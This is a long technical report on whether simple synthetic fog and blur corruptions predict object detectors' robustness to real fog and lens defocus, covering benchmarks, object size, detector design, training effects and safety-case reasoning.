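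The airlight must also be estimated. Simulators often take it from the brightest distant part of the clear picture, which on a sunny day is blue sky, so the fog comes out blue. Mohamed and Huang measured over 2,000 real daytime fog pictures and found almost equal amounts of red, green and blue. The average brightness was about 0.64 in one dataset and 0.85 in another. *FogGuard* (2024), a method for training detectors, uses a constant 0.5, darker than either average. In a uniform blend, the choice of grey only shifts the overall brightness, because the contrast between two objects is 1 − α times what it was. In haze, the airlight also affects the contrast between objects at different distances, as it did for the two coats.

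### Equal density and unequal difficulty

Comparing a blend with haze requires matching their strengths, and β alone is not enough for this because the same value can mean different fogs in different papers. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) points out that Foggy Cityscapes uses values such as 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, while another study uses 2, 3 and 4. The second set is hundreds of times larger because the two studies measure distance on different scales, not because its fog is hundreds of times thicker. Foggy Cityscapes measures distance in metres, so its values correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 metres. The other study estimates distance from single pictures, and its values can't be converted to visibility in metres unless someone calibrates its scale.

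If software rescales distances separately for each picture, even a constant β loses its physical meaning. The far wall of a room and a hill on the horizon may both be assigned the maximum distance and fade equally. Testers need distances in metres to claim that a detector works at 200 metres' visibility.

A detector can also perform very differently under two corruptions that leave whole pictures with nearly the same contrast. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested person detectors on drone pictures with nine corruptions. Two of these, smoke and dust, use the haze equation with a transmission that varies across the frame. At the highest severity, the two had almost the same contrast (0.0475 and 0.0489) and the same average transmission, about a quarter. YOLOv11 found 39.1 per cent of the people in smoke but 5.8 per cent in dust.

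The smoke was neutral grey. The dust was brown and coarse-grained, and its density varied over patches of a different size. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not test these differences separately, so any of them could have caused the gap. The grain is a plausible cause, since it obscures detail that the haze has already weakened. Whatever the cause, a blend with the same overall contrast as a haze could make a detector look almost seven times better or worse than the haze would.

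The severities in AegisBench do not correspond to measured smoke or dust from real disasters. By contrast, *CrowdCC* keeps two appearance statistics each for rain and snow within the range found in real bad-weather photographs. According to its documentation, this checks only appearance, not whether robustness rankings carry over to real weather. The same limit would apply to a fog mutator tuned to look like real fog.

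### From flat fog to depth-based fog

Predicting robustness to real fog from robustness to a uniform blend takes two steps, first from the blend to depth-based haze and then from that haze to real fog. The ideal test of the first step would run the same detectors on the same pictures with a uniform blend and with depth-based haze, at several strengths. It is unclear from the 2018 Carnegie Mellon abstract whether haze was among the cases where prediction worked, and no later study appears to have directly measured this step for object detectors.

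*SemSegBench & DetecBench* comes closest to a direct comparison, since it tested detectors on the same COCO pictures with both texture fog and the depth-based fog of Kar and colleagues. But the strong correlation it reports is between averages over families of corruptions, and it gives no correlation between the two fogs.

In the benchmark's results, detectors failed almost completely under a few of the depth-based corruptions, including fog, but kept reasonable scores under most others. According to the benchmark, researchers can usually skip the depth-based family because the flat one gives similar results, except when they are studying the specific corruptions where detectors collapse, such as fog. The strong average correlation is therefore not evidence that flat fog predicts depth-based fog. The collapse suggests that flat fog does not predict the level of performance under depth-based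 fog, and a developer who had tested only flat fog would have had no warning of it.

The depth-based fog may have been too thick. Kar and colleagues matched its strength to that of the texture fog using the average structural similarity of indoor pictures. Many COCO pictures show outdoor scenes, where distances vary far more, and COCO has no measured distances. The same setting could easily obscure much more of an outdoor picture than of an indoor one. If so, the scores collapsed because the severities were poorly matched, and a weaker depth-based fog might have given scores close to those for texture fog. Only results at several severities could separate the two explanations.

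The collapse also makes it hard to rank the detectors. But the benchmark already includes the individual results, so anyone could correlate detector scores under its two fogs and check whether texture-fog scores are better than clean scores at predicting which detectors hold up under the other fog. This would still test a random texture instead of a uniform blend.

Without direct measurements, the case for the first step rests mainly on geometry. The blend should predict well if the people and their backgrounds are all at similar distances, but badly if those distances vary widely. It should also work better for light haze than for dense fog. At a visibility of 1 kilometre, 97 per cent of the light from a person at 10 metres reaches the camera, and 74 per cent from a person at 100 metres, so a blend that removes 15 per cent is within about 12 percentage points of the correct value for both.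 At a visibility of 200 metres, any single blend is off by at least about 32 points for one of them.

### From depth-based fog to real fog

Mohamed and Huang provide the most direct evidence on the second step, although they designed their experiment to study training data. They trained three versions of the detector Faster R-CNN: one on clear pictures, one on pictures with synthetic fog at 150 metres' visibility, and one on pictures with synthetic fog at visibilities from 50 to 300 metres. The clear pictures came from the Waymo Open Dataset, a large set of driving scenes. They tested each version on clear Waymo pictures, Waymo pictures with synthetic fog, and 1,140 real fog pictures from another driving dataset, Seeing Through Fog. The table gives mean average precision out of 100, averaged over three training runs.

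| Training pictures | Clear test | Synthetic fog, 50–300 m | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 33.5 | 24.9 | 6.5 |
| Fog at 150 m | 29.3 | 30.5 | 6.3 |
| Fog at 50–300 m | 30.8 | 31.2 | 5.9 |

The three models' ranking in real fog was the reverse of their ranking in synthetic fog. The model trained on varied fog was the best in synthetic fog and the worst in real fog, where the model trained without fog came first. The clear scores put two of the three pairs in the right order, so a developer choosing among these models would have done better to use those than the synthetic fog scores.

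This result is striking, but it is weaker than it looks. The two fog-trained models learned from the same simulator that produced the synthetic test, which gave them an advantage they did not have on real fog. The real pictures also came from a different dataset, with other cameras and roads. A detector trained directly on some of the real fog pictures scored 25.5 on the rest, so the fog did not make detection impossible, and much of the drop to about 6 may come from the change of dataset. Mohamed and Huang did not report scores on clear pictures from the same source as the real fog, which would have shown how much. The differences between the three real fog scores are tiny in absolute terms, although larger than the variation between training runs.

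A second comparison is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Mohamed and Huang trained the same detector once on clear pictures from KITTI and once on Multifog KITTI, a version of that dataset with another team's synthetic fog. Both models scored 6.0 on the real fog pictures, so training on fog from a different simulator gave no advantage either.

The study by Agnihotri and colleagues compares texture fog with real fog, so it covers both steps at once. With a correlation of 0.349, differences in texture fog scores account for only about 12 per cent of the variation in real fog scores, compared with 75 per cent for snow. The real pictures came from ACDC, which was recorded in streets similar to the Cityscapes streets that the models had trained on, so the change of place is less of a problem than it was for Mohamed and Huang. But these models are not detectors, and the result doesn't show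 which of the two steps weakens the correlation, so a depth-based fog might have predicted the real scores much better.

#### Realism is not prediction

Synthetic fog that looks realistic to people does not necessarily predict a detector's losses in real fog. Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people pairs of synthetic fog pictures with matched visibility, one from their own simulator and one from Multifog KITTI. The participants chose the new simulator's picture as more realistic in 93 per cent of 440 comparisons. But when Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on fog from each method and then trained them further on real fog, with the same distance estimates for both methods, the final scores did not differ significantly. People immediately notice a wrong tint or a clear patch of sky, but a detector may not rely on either, so a mutator that looks slightly wrong could still predict a detector's losses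 well.

#### Why real fog data settles so little

Few pictures of real fog have labelled objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Foggy Driving, which accompanied Foggy Cityscapes, has only 101 pictures. If a detector misses 20 of the 100 people in a test set, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 28 per cent. A set of that size can confirm that a detector fails badly in fog, but it can't show which of two good detectors is better.

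Most pictures of real fog and haze, like photographs with real blur, have no clean counterpart. ACDC includes clear pictures taken at about the same places, but the cars and pedestrians have moved. RTTS, a set of real hazy pictures that researchers often use for detectors, has no distance data, so a tester can't check whether the objects a detector misses are mostly far away, as the haze equation predicts.

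A fog chamber solves the pairing problem, because an experimenter can photograph the same dummy in the same position before and after filling the room with fog. But its short length limits what it can test. Mohamed and Huang mention a fog model for laser scanners that another team built from measurements in a 30-metre chamber. To fade a dummy at 30 metres as much as fog with 200-metre visibility fades a person at 100 metres, the chamber needs fog with a visibility of only 60 metres. The transmission then matches, but the dummy appears more than three times as tall in the picture as the person would. Such a chamber can therefore check the haze equation and the effect of noise, but it can't reproduce the small, faint figures that a detector is most likely to miss on a road.

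### Synthetic fog as training data

Most papers on synthetic fog use it to train detectors, not to test whether robustness to simple blends predicts robustness to haze. *FogGuard*, for example, trains the YOLO detector to cope with fog and estimates distances with MiDaS to make the synthetic fog more realistic. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) pairs computer-generated drone scenes in clear and bad weather. It first measures how much the weather harms detectors, then uses the images mainly to train detectors for real scenes. All the bad conditions lowered performance, mostly because the detectors missed drones rather than reporting false ones.

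Synthetic fog can be useful for training without accurately predicting how detectors perform in real fog. Suppose training on it raises every detector's score in real fog by five points. Scores in synthetic fog could still rank the detectors wrongly or understate their losses in real fog. A mutator could also predict losses accurately even if training on its images didn't improve a network.

Training results also depend on choices unrelated to the fog's realism. Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on synthetic fog and then on real fog. With the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the network, the detectors scored between 23.6 and 24.9 on real fog, worse than the 25.5 of a detector trained without the synthetic stage. With a rate ten times higher, they scored between 25.7 and 26.7. The synthetic pictures were the same in both cases, so neither the harm nor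 the benefit is much evidence of how faithfully they represent fog.

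## How object size, detector design and training change the match

A Gaussian blur can predict the effect of defocus well for one detector and badly for another. Even for a single detector, the prediction may be accurate for people near the camera but not for people far away. Object size is the simplest reason for these differences because its effect follows from geometry.

### Object size

The camera in the defocus example above has a focal length of 2,000 pixels (6 mm divided by a pixel width of 3 µm). A person's height in the image is their real height times the focal length, divided by their distance from the camera. Someone 1.7 metres tall is therefore 170 pixels tall at 20 metres and 34 pixels tall at 100 metres. If the lens is misfocused at 0.5 metres, the blur circle is about 12 pixels wide at both distances.

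At 20 metres, 12 pixels cover 12 centimetres of the person. The blur removes the face and the folds of the clothes, but the head, trunk and legs remain distinct. At 100 metres, 12 pixels cover 60 centimetres, more than the width of the shoulders, so the blur merges the figure into an upright smudge.

The difference between a disc and a Gaussian also matters more for the far person. The two blurs have almost the same effect on patterns that repeat every 20 pixels or more, but clearly different effects on those that repeat every 10. At 20 metres, 20 pixels cover 20 centimetres, and much of a body's outline is coarser than that. At 100 metres, 20 pixels cover a metre, so the head, arms and legs fall in the range where the blurs differ. With the same detector, a Gaussian blur test could predict misses well at 20 metres and badly at 100.

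This argument is based on optics rather than measurements. Müller and colleagues also expected lens blur to affect detection of small, distant objects most, but did not split their results by object size.

An average over all sizes can hide the problem. Here is an invented test set of 1,000 people:

| Size in the picture | People | Missed in blur test | Missed in defocus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 800 | 40 (5%) | 24 (3%) |
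| Small | 200 | 60 (30%) | 90 (45%) |
| All | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 114 (11%) |

The blur test predicts the overall miss rate to within 1.4 percentage points, but it understates the miss rate for small figures by 15 percentage points. Reporting each size separately would reveal this if each group is large enough. With 200 small figures, a measured miss rate of 45 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 points.

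Some detectors find few small objects even in clean pictures. *Hands-on Evaluation of Visual Transformers for Object Recognition and Detection* (2025) reports that YOLOS, a detector built entirely as a transformer, has an average precision of 61.2 on large COCO objects and 16 on small ones. DETR, which adds a transformer to a convolutional network, scores 61 and 21. A detector that starts at 16 on small objects can lose at most 16 points there, so most of its overall loss under blur comes from larger objects, for which the Gaussian and the disc should agree best. The two blurs could therefore appear to match very closely in its overall score, mainly because it was already missing most of the small objects.

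### Detector design

Arsenos, Karampinis and colleagues (2024), in *Common Corruptions for Evaluating and Enhancing Robustness in Air-to-Air Visual Object Detection*, tested eight detectors on pictures of aircraft taken from other aircraft, where the objects are typically small. They used seven corruptions at four severities. Two of these, near focus and far focus, imitate a lens focused on the near or the far part of the scene. Distant aircraft should blur more under near focus, and every detector did lose more points of average precision there:

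| Detector | Clean score | Loss, far focus | Loss, near focus | Near loss ÷ far loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 64.6 | 6.3 | 20.1 | 3.2 |
| YOLOv8 | 56.4 | 6.2 | 20.1 | 3.2 |
| DiffusionDet | 63.8 | 15.5 | 31.0 | 2.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 52.9 | 14.5 | 28.0 | 1.9 |
| DETR | 58.7 | 20.0 | 36.4 | 1.8 |
| RetinaNet | 35.7 | 10.7 | 19.6 | 1.8 |
| YOLOX | 69.3 | 17.7 | 31.4 | 1.8 |
| CenterNet2 | 66.2 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 1.5 |

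The last column gives the factor for predicting near-focus loss from far-focus loss, and it varies more than twofold. Applying CenterNet2's factor to YOLOv5 would predict a near-focus loss of about 10 points, half the measured loss, so a correction learned on one detector can fail badly on another. Neither corruption is a plain Gaussian blur, so the table doesn't show how well Gaussian blur would have predicted these losses.

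The detectors' ranking carried over much better than their level of robustness. Ranking them by the share of their clean score they kept under far focus correctly ordered 25 of the 28 pairs under near focus, compared with 19 when ranking by clean score. But robustness to blur predicted robustness to fog poorly. DiffusionDet and CenterNet2 both kept about half their clean score under near focus, but in simulated fog DiffusionDet lost 1.3 points and CenterNet2 lost 12.2.

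Arsenos and colleagues suggest that multi-stage detectors are more fragile than one-stage detectors such as the YOLO family, which predict boxes in a single pass. Multi-stage detectors first propose regions that may contain an object and then refine them, so bad proposals could spoil the second step. Their results only partly fit this hypothesis. RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, kept a smaller share of its clean score under near focus than three of the four multi-stage detectors. Each detector also followed its own training recipe, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of design and training.

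#### Backbones

Developers can often replace a detector's backbone, the part that turns the picture into features, while keeping the rest. The backbone appears to explain much of the difference between detectors in the OpticsBench results of Müller and colleagues given earlier. The three detectors that kept less than half of their clean score all have a ResNet-50 backbone, an older convolutional network, and the other five do not. Cascade R-CNN is one of the three, but the closely related Cascade Mask R-CNN, which uses the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt, kept at least half of its clean score.

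Whether a detector uses a transformer does not explain how well it did. Mask R-CNN with a Swin transformer backbone did no better than the detector with a ConvNeXt backbone. Deformable DETR has a transformer but takes its features from a ResNet-50, and it did about as badly as the other ResNet-50 detectors. Newer backbones usually come with newer training methods, so part of their advantage may come from the training.

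In the same study, how well the disc blur matched the lens faults depended on the detector. At severity 3, DINO, YOLOX and Mask R-CNN made similar numbers of labelling errors under the disc and all the lens faults. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN made the fewest under the disc and the most under astigmatism and coma, so a disc test would have understated their labelling errors under the lens faults.

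The pattern was nearly reversed for badly placed boxes. DINO, YOLOX, Mask R-CNN and Cascade Mask R-CNN made the most placement errors under coma, while Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN made similar numbers under coma and the disc. One possible reason is that weaker detectors miss many blurred objects completely, so they have fewer boxes to misplace. The right proxy might therefore depend on whether a robot must locate a person precisely or only detect them.

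Recent detectors look more alike when researchers average over many corruptions. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and the transformer-based RT-DETR on COCO images with mixed corruptions, and the performance of all four declined similarly as severity rose. This doesn't show that Gaussian blur predicts defocus equally well for all four.

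Comparing detectors across papers is even riskier, because toolkits define severity levels differently. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured how much two common versions of Gaussian blur change COCO images in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*. In the version from an image-quality toolkit, level 1 has no measurable effect, and level 3 is about as strong as level 1 in the ImageNet-C version. So a detector that copes with level 3 in one paper may be no more robust than one that fails at level 3 in another.

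#### Resizing

Many detectors first resize every picture to a fixed size. Becker and colleagues used an input size of 640 pixels. Resizing a 1,920-pixel-wide picture to that width shrinks it by a factor of three, so a blur circle 6 pixels wide becomes 2 pixels wide. A Gaussian closely matches a disc smaller than about 2.4 pixels, so this detector receives nearly the same picture whether the blur is a Gaussian or a disc. A detector that works at full resolution receives the 6-pixel disc, which a Gaussian matches less closely. Gaussian blur is therefore a better substitute for defocus when the detector shrinks the picture, although nobody appears to have measured how much this changes the detections.

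The order of blurring and resizing also matters. A lens blurs the scene before any resizing, so a test that imitates a particular lens should also blur first. If the tester shrinks a picture by a factor of three and then applies a Gaussian 3 pixels wide, the effect is that of a 9-pixel Gaussian on the original. Müller and colleagues blurred their ImageNet pictures after resizing them, because shrinking would have weakened the blur. This makes sense for a stress test, but their blur widths are in pixels of the resized picture, not the camera's original.

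#### Texture and feature pyramids

Results published by Müller and colleagues in 2025 give little support to the popular explanation that networks differ because some rely on fine texture, which blur destroys, while others rely on outlines. If this were right, networks trained to ignore texture should resist blur better. One way to train them is with stylized pictures, which keep an object's shape but replace its texture with that of a painting. Two ResNet-50 classifiers trained this way kept 56 and 50 per cent of their clean accuracy on OpticsBench, compared with 53 per cent for a standard ResNet-50. However, the comparison is not entirely fair, because the standard network had the benefit of more recent weights.

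The amount of detail a task requires may matter as much as the network. The same team adapted five classifiers to recognize flowers and then car models. Under the same lens faults, average accuracy fell by 34 points for flowers and by 53 for cars. The larger drop may be because telling similar cars apart can depend on a badge or the shape of a lamp, but the car task also had more classes and the training settings differed. In these tests, a Swin transformer was about as accurate under the defocus-or-spherical fault as under the disc blur, but ResNet-50 was clearly less accurate under the lens fault, so a disc test would have overestimated its robustness to that fault.

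Feature pyramids are another plausible cause. A detector with a feature pyramid detects small objects in fine feature maps and large objects in coarse ones. The 34-pixel person is about one cell tall in a map with one cell for every 32 pixels, and about four cells tall in a map with one cell for every 8 pixels. A pyramid should therefore help with small objects in clean pictures, but blur could reduce this advantage because the fine maps depend on the detail that blur removes first.

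This is also a hypothesis. The original DETR, which has no pyramid, kept 38 per cent of its clean score on small aircraft under near focus, the lowest share of the eight detectors. But it differs from the others in many other ways. A proper test would be to train one detector with and without a pyramid, then compare how much each version's score on small objects drops under Gaussian blur and under defocus.

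### The overlap score

Training offers a more controlled way to find out which corruptions resemble each other from a network's point of view. The overlap score mentioned earlier measures how much training on each of two corruptions helps with the other. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, calculated it from three copies of the same network. The standard copy *s* trains on clean pictures only, *m*₁ also trains on corruption 1, and *m*₂ also trains on corruption 2. R₁(*m*) is the share of its clean accuracy that network *m* keeps under corruption 1, and R₂(*m*) is the share it keeps under corruption 2. The score is

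O = max{0, ½ · [(R₂(*m*₁) − R₂(*s*)) / (R₂(*m*₂) − R₂(*s*)) + (R₁(*m*₂) − R₁(*s*)) / (R₁(*m*₁) − R₁(*s*))]}

The first fraction is the improvement on corruption 2 from training on corruption 1, divided by the improvement from training on corruption 2 itself. The second fraction swaps the corruptions. A score of 0 means training on one corruption gives no net help with the other, and a score of 1 means it helps as much as training on the other.

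For example, suppose a standard network keeps 40 per cent of its accuracy under both Gaussian blur and a defocus disc. After training on Gaussian blur, it keeps 80 per cent under Gaussian blur and 70 under the disc. After training on the disc, it keeps 75 per cent under Gaussian blur and 80 under the disc. The fractions are 30/40 and 35/40, so the overlap is 0.81.

The score is an average, so it can hide a one-sided relationship. Fractions of 0.2 and 1 give an overlap of 0.6, even though training on the first corruption barely helps with the second. A developer who plans to train a detector on simple blur so that it can handle defocus needs the fraction for that direction.

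Laugros and colleagues calculated the score for every pair among 40 corruptions, using a small classifier and 100 ImageNet classes. They then grouped corruptions with similar patterns of overlap into six categories. One was a mixture, and the other five had obvious themes: blurs, spatial changes (such as rotation), lighting and contrast, fine-grained artefacts, and colour.

To check whether the categories held for ordinary networks, they tested 21 classifiers with various designs and training methods on all 40 corruptions. The correlation between the classifiers' accuracy losses averaged 0.67 for pairs of corruptions in the same category and 0.10 for pairs in different ones. A classifier's loss under one blur is therefore a fair guide to its loss under another, but usually almost no guide to its loss under a colour change. A blur test is equally unlikely to predict its loss under reduced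 contrast, which belongs to the lighting category.

The 0.67 figure covers all the categories, not just blur. It also comes from classifiers and from corruptions that ignore distance, so it is better evidence for predicting robustness from one simple blur to another than from simple blur to distance-dependent defocus.

### Real blur and broader changes

These categories help reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues found that robustness to artificial blur predicts accuracy on photographs with real blur. According to Laugros and colleagues, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori and colleagues, 2020) found that robustness to the usual synthetic corruptions does not correlate with robustness to natural changes in the data.

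Real and artificial blur remove much the same information from a picture, so they probably belong to the same category. Natural changes are a much broader category that includes new viewpoints, different backgrounds and drawings of familiar objects, none of which resembles blur. A network that recognizes blurred chairs well can still fail to recognize a chair lying on its side.

Laugros and colleagues found that robustness to a broader set of corruptions better predicts robustness to natural changes. They used the same 21 classifiers to compare sets of six corruptions with five collections of natural changes. The average correlation was 0.67 when the six corruptions came from two categories and 0.72 when they came from all six categories. It rose to 0.75 with 18 corruptions spread evenly over the categories, compared with 0.70 for ImageNet-C.

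Those correlations are much higher than Taori and colleagues' finding would suggest. The choice of classifiers may explain some of the gap, because the 21 range from a small ResNet-18 to very large networks trained on huge amounts of extra data, which tend to do better on everything. The modest gain from covering more categories is better evidence, because it comes from comparing sets of the same size on the same networks.

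The flight tests of Arsenos and colleagues allow a similar check for detectors. They collected 10,641 pictures from two drones, with cameras, surroundings, lighting and weather that differed from the training data. They concluded that detectors that scored better under synthetic corruptions also tended to do better on these flights, with CenterNet2 as a notable exception. Average scores under corruption put 18 of the 28 pairs of detectors in the same order as the flights, while clean scores put 22 pairs in the same order. The share of its clean score that a detector kept under near focus predicted the share it kept on the flights no better than chance, with 14 of the 28 pairs in the right order.

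The flights show that a focus test can be useless for predicting performance under a general change of conditions, even with detectors and objects of the right kind. They did not test defocus, so we can't tell from them whether the near-focus results would predict performance under a real lens fault.

### Training on the proxy

A network's training data can change its resistance to blur even when the training images aren't deliberately corrupted. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) reports that models trained on COCO were less resistant to noise and strong blur than models trained on a smaller set of pictures of tools. The paper suggests that the tools' structure and colours survive blurring, but also notes that objects are easier to identify in simple pictures. Part of the difference may therefore come from the simplicity of the pictures rather than from what the models learned.

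Adding the proxy itself to the training data is a more serious problem. Suppose a detector does badly on a Gaussian blur test, so its developer adds images with that blur to the training set. The detector learns to handle that particular blur, and its test score rises sharply. Its performance in defocus may improve too, but probably by less. Any relationship between the two scores that the developer measured on other detectors no longer applies to this detector.

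OpticsAugment, a training method from Müller and colleagues, provides real numbers for this. It blurs each training picture with a randomly chosen lens fault, such as astigmatism or coma, and mixes the result with the original picture in random proportions. The team trained five classifiers with and without it. They left the uniform disc out of the training but included it in the tests, so the lens faults can play the part of the proxy and the disc that of the target. At severity 3, the accuracies in per cent were:

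| Network | Lens faults, ordinary training | Disc, ordinary training | Lens faults, OpticsAugment | Disc, OpticsAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 28.3 | 32.0 | 57.8 | 50.4 |
| EfficientNet | 28.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 | 39.0 |
| MobileNet | 24.4 | 26.3 | 39.2 | 36.3 |
| ResNet101 | 40.3 | 39.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| ResNeXt50 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 55.7 | 49.5 |

Much of the robustness gained from OpticsAugment training transferred to disc blur. All five networks improved, and their gains under disc blur were 47 to 80 per cent of their average gains under the lens faults. With ordinary training, four of the five did slightly better under disc blur than under the lens faults, but after OpticsAugment all five did worse under disc blur, by 3 to 7 points. If a developer required an accuracy of 55 per cent, DenseNet161 and ResNeXt50 would pass the lens-fault test but fail under disc blur.

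A proxy can still predict performance on the target corruption if training includes neither. As described earlier, the ordinary networks scored about 3.7 points higher under Gaussian blur than under a disc of equal width. OpticsAugment training used neither blur. For DenseNet161, EfficientNet and MobileNet trained this way, subtracting 3.7 points from the Gaussian score still predicts the disc score to within about two points in eight of nine cases at severities 2 to 4. The exception is DenseNet161 at severity 4, where the prediction is more than 4 points too high.

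OpticsAugment also helped with corruptions that are not blurs. Over the 19 corruptions in the extended ImageNet-C set, it raised the accuracy of the five networks by 5.3 points on average. At severity 3, EfficientNet gained 11.6 points in texture fog but only 6.8 under disc blur, which is much more like the training blurs. At the same severity, accuracy under JPEG compression rose by only 1 to 4 points for DenseNet161, EfficientNet and MobileNet. The categories of Laugros and colleagues are a useful guide to transfer, but training can also help with corruptions outside the category it targets.

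There is less evidence on detectors. In 2025, Müller and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on COCO with OpticsAugment, which improved its mean average precision under blur by an average of 7.7 per cent. Arsenos and colleagues fine-tuned their eight detectors on synthetic corruptions. All eight then did better on the real flights, but the gain varied widely between detectors, from 0.8 points for DiffusionDet to 11.3 for YOLOv5.

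Combining training methods can improve one robustness score while lowering another. When Müller and colleagues added AugMix, a method that mixes several simple distortions, to OpticsAugment, the networks improved further on common corruptions but got worse on OpticsBench, which tests robustness to lens faults. Testing only on common corruptions would have missed this decline.

#### From a robust classifier to a detector

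Most detectors start from a backbone already trained to classify ImageNet pictures. A developer might therefore choose a backbone that does well on blurred ImageNet pictures and expect the finished detector to do well too. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, tested this with three ResNet-50s and a small Swin transformer of similar size. One ResNet-50 was trained normally, one with ANT, which adds noise, and one with DeepAugment and AugMix, which distort pictures in many ways.

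They first built detectors on COCO with the backbones frozen, so that training could not change them. The table shows the share of its clean score that each detector lost:

| Backbone | Lost to noise | Lost to blur |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 36% | 44% |
| ResNet-50, ANT | 22% | 39% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 16% | 29% |
| Swin transformer, ordinary training | 18% | 38% |

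Training on noise reduced the loss from noise by 14 percentage points but the loss from blur by only 5, which is the pattern to expect when a developer trains on the proxy. The broader training of DeepAugment and AugMix reduced both losses.

Developers usually fine-tune the whole detector, and this reversed the robustness ranking of the two best backbones. Over 15 corruptions, the detector whose backbone was trained with DeepAugment and AugMix lost 21.8 per cent of its clean score, while the one with the Swin backbone lost 18.1 per cent. As an ImageNet classifier, the DeepAugment and AugMix network had been much more robust than Swin, with a drop of 9.1 per cent compared with 15.1 per cent.

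Yamada and Otani suggest that further training can erase robustness a network learned from distorted pictures, but not robustness that comes from its structure. The averages for the fully trained detectors cover noise, weather and other effects as well as blur, so the detectors could rank differently under blur alone. Even so, a developer who wants to know how a detector handles blur has to test the finished detector, because relying on the backbone's result may lead to the wrong choice.

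## What a proxy result can support in a safety argument

A developer who has tested the finished detector under blur still has to work out what the result means for people near the machine. Engineers do this in a *safety argument*, which consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and the reasoning that links the two. The complete document is a safety case. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that a safety case supports a claim about a system in a particular operating context. For example, a robot may be acceptably safe at walking pace in an orchard but dangerous with the same detector at road speed.

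### From a blur test to a safe robot

Suppose a robot maker requires the detector to find 95 per cent of the people within 20 metres. The detector does this under a Gaussian blur 3 pixels wide, and the maker wants to conclude that the robot is acceptably safe when its lens is out of focus. The full chain has four statements:

1. The detector finds 95 per cent of the people in pictures with a Gaussian blur 3 pixels wide.
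2. It would also find 95 per cent of them in pictures from a contextual mutator that imitates the misfocused lens.
3. It would find 95 per cent of people through a real lens with the same fault.
4. The robot is acceptably safe when its lens has that fault.

Only the first statement is a test result. Going from the first to the second assumes that the shape of the blur and its dependence on distance make little difference to this detector. Going from the second to the third assumes that the simulation has the right distances, lens and noise. The last step goes from the detector to the whole robot, so it also depends on the robot's speed, braking and other sensors, and on what the software does after a missed detection.

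Writing out each step of a safety argument makes a missing step easier to spot. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a detector that must find a stop sign in 95 per cent of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. They translate this into a required mean average precision of 0.90. In an illustrative graph, the detector falls below that score once the fog level exceeds 0.5. They reason that if the fog expected in normal operation is below 0.5, the developer may argue that the detector is robust enough.

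The fog level in this example comes from *DeepCert*, where it is the strength of a uniform blend, so the visibility that a level of 0.5 represents depends on the distance to the object. For a sign 80 metres away, it corresponds to fog with a visibility of about 350 metres. In fog with a visibility of 200 metres, only 30 per cent of the sign's light reaches the camera, which corresponds to a level of 0.7, and the detector in the graph fails at that level. To repair the argument, the developer could convert the expected fog to a blend level at 80 metres and show that the blend is a fair substitute for haze at that distance.

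For some networks, *DeepCert* can also prove mathematically that no blend up to a given strength changes the network's prediction on a particular picture. The proof makes the first statement in the chain certain for those pictures, but it doesn't support the second, because it covers only blends, not haze.

### Strong links can make a weak chain

A developer might have good evidence for each step and assume that the whole chain is nearly as good. Correlations don't work like this. Let *r*₁₂ be the correlation between detectors' losses under the simple and the contextual mutator, and *r*₂₃ the correlation between their losses under the contextual mutator and in the real condition. The correlation between the simple mutator and the real condition, *r*₁₃, can then lie anywhere in the range

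*r*₁₂*r*₂₃ ± √[(1 − *r*₁₂²)(1 − *r*₂₃²)]

If both links have a correlation of 0.8, the correlation between blur-test results and real losses can be anywhere from 0.28 to 1. At 0.28, the blur test would account for only about 8 per cent of the variation in those losses.

| Correlation of each link | Lowest possible end-to-end correlation | End-to-end correlation if the unexplained parts are unrelated |
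|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 |

The low values arise when the real losses depend mostly on something that the contextual mutator includes and the simple one omits. Suppose detectors differ in how well they resist blur and in how well they handle the outline of a sharp worker against blurred trees. Blur resistance might dominate the contextual mutator's results, which would then correlate strongly with those from Gaussian blur. If outlines matter far more through the real lens, the contextual mutator's results can still correlate well with the real ones, while the Gaussian blur results barely do.

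The worst case is unlikely, and 0.64 is a more natural guess if nothing is known about the unexplained parts. But a safety argument shouldn't rest on an unchecked guess. Adding a third correlation of 0.8, between the detector's losses and the robot's accidents, lowers the minimum to −0.35.

The formula also assumes that all the correlations come from the same set of cases. The correlation of 0.80 between depth-aware defocus and After Effects defocus was calculated across pictures within one network, so a developer can't use the formula to combine it with a correlation calculated across networks.

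A limit on the error of each link is more useful than a correlation for deciding whether to accept one detector. Suppose a detector's loss under the defocus mutator is never more than 3 points above its loss under blur, and its loss through the real lens is never more than 2 points above its loss under the mutator. A detector that loses 4 points under blur will then lose at most 9 through the real lens, which is acceptable if the maximum allowed loss is 10. The worst-case errors add up to 5 points, so the developer knows how much margin the blur test needs. Such limits are hard to justify after testing only a few detectors.

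### A failed test and a passed test

Suppose a developer produces 20 versions of a detector in a year, and five of them would be unacceptable with a misfocused lens. Four of those five fail the blur test, but so do three of the 15 acceptable versions.

The test is useful for deciding which versions to examine more closely. The developer has to try only seven versions with a real misfocused lens instead of 20, and the three false alarms waste only some engineering time. If the developer releases every version that passes, one of the 13 released versions is unacceptable, and the developer may not find out until there is an accident.

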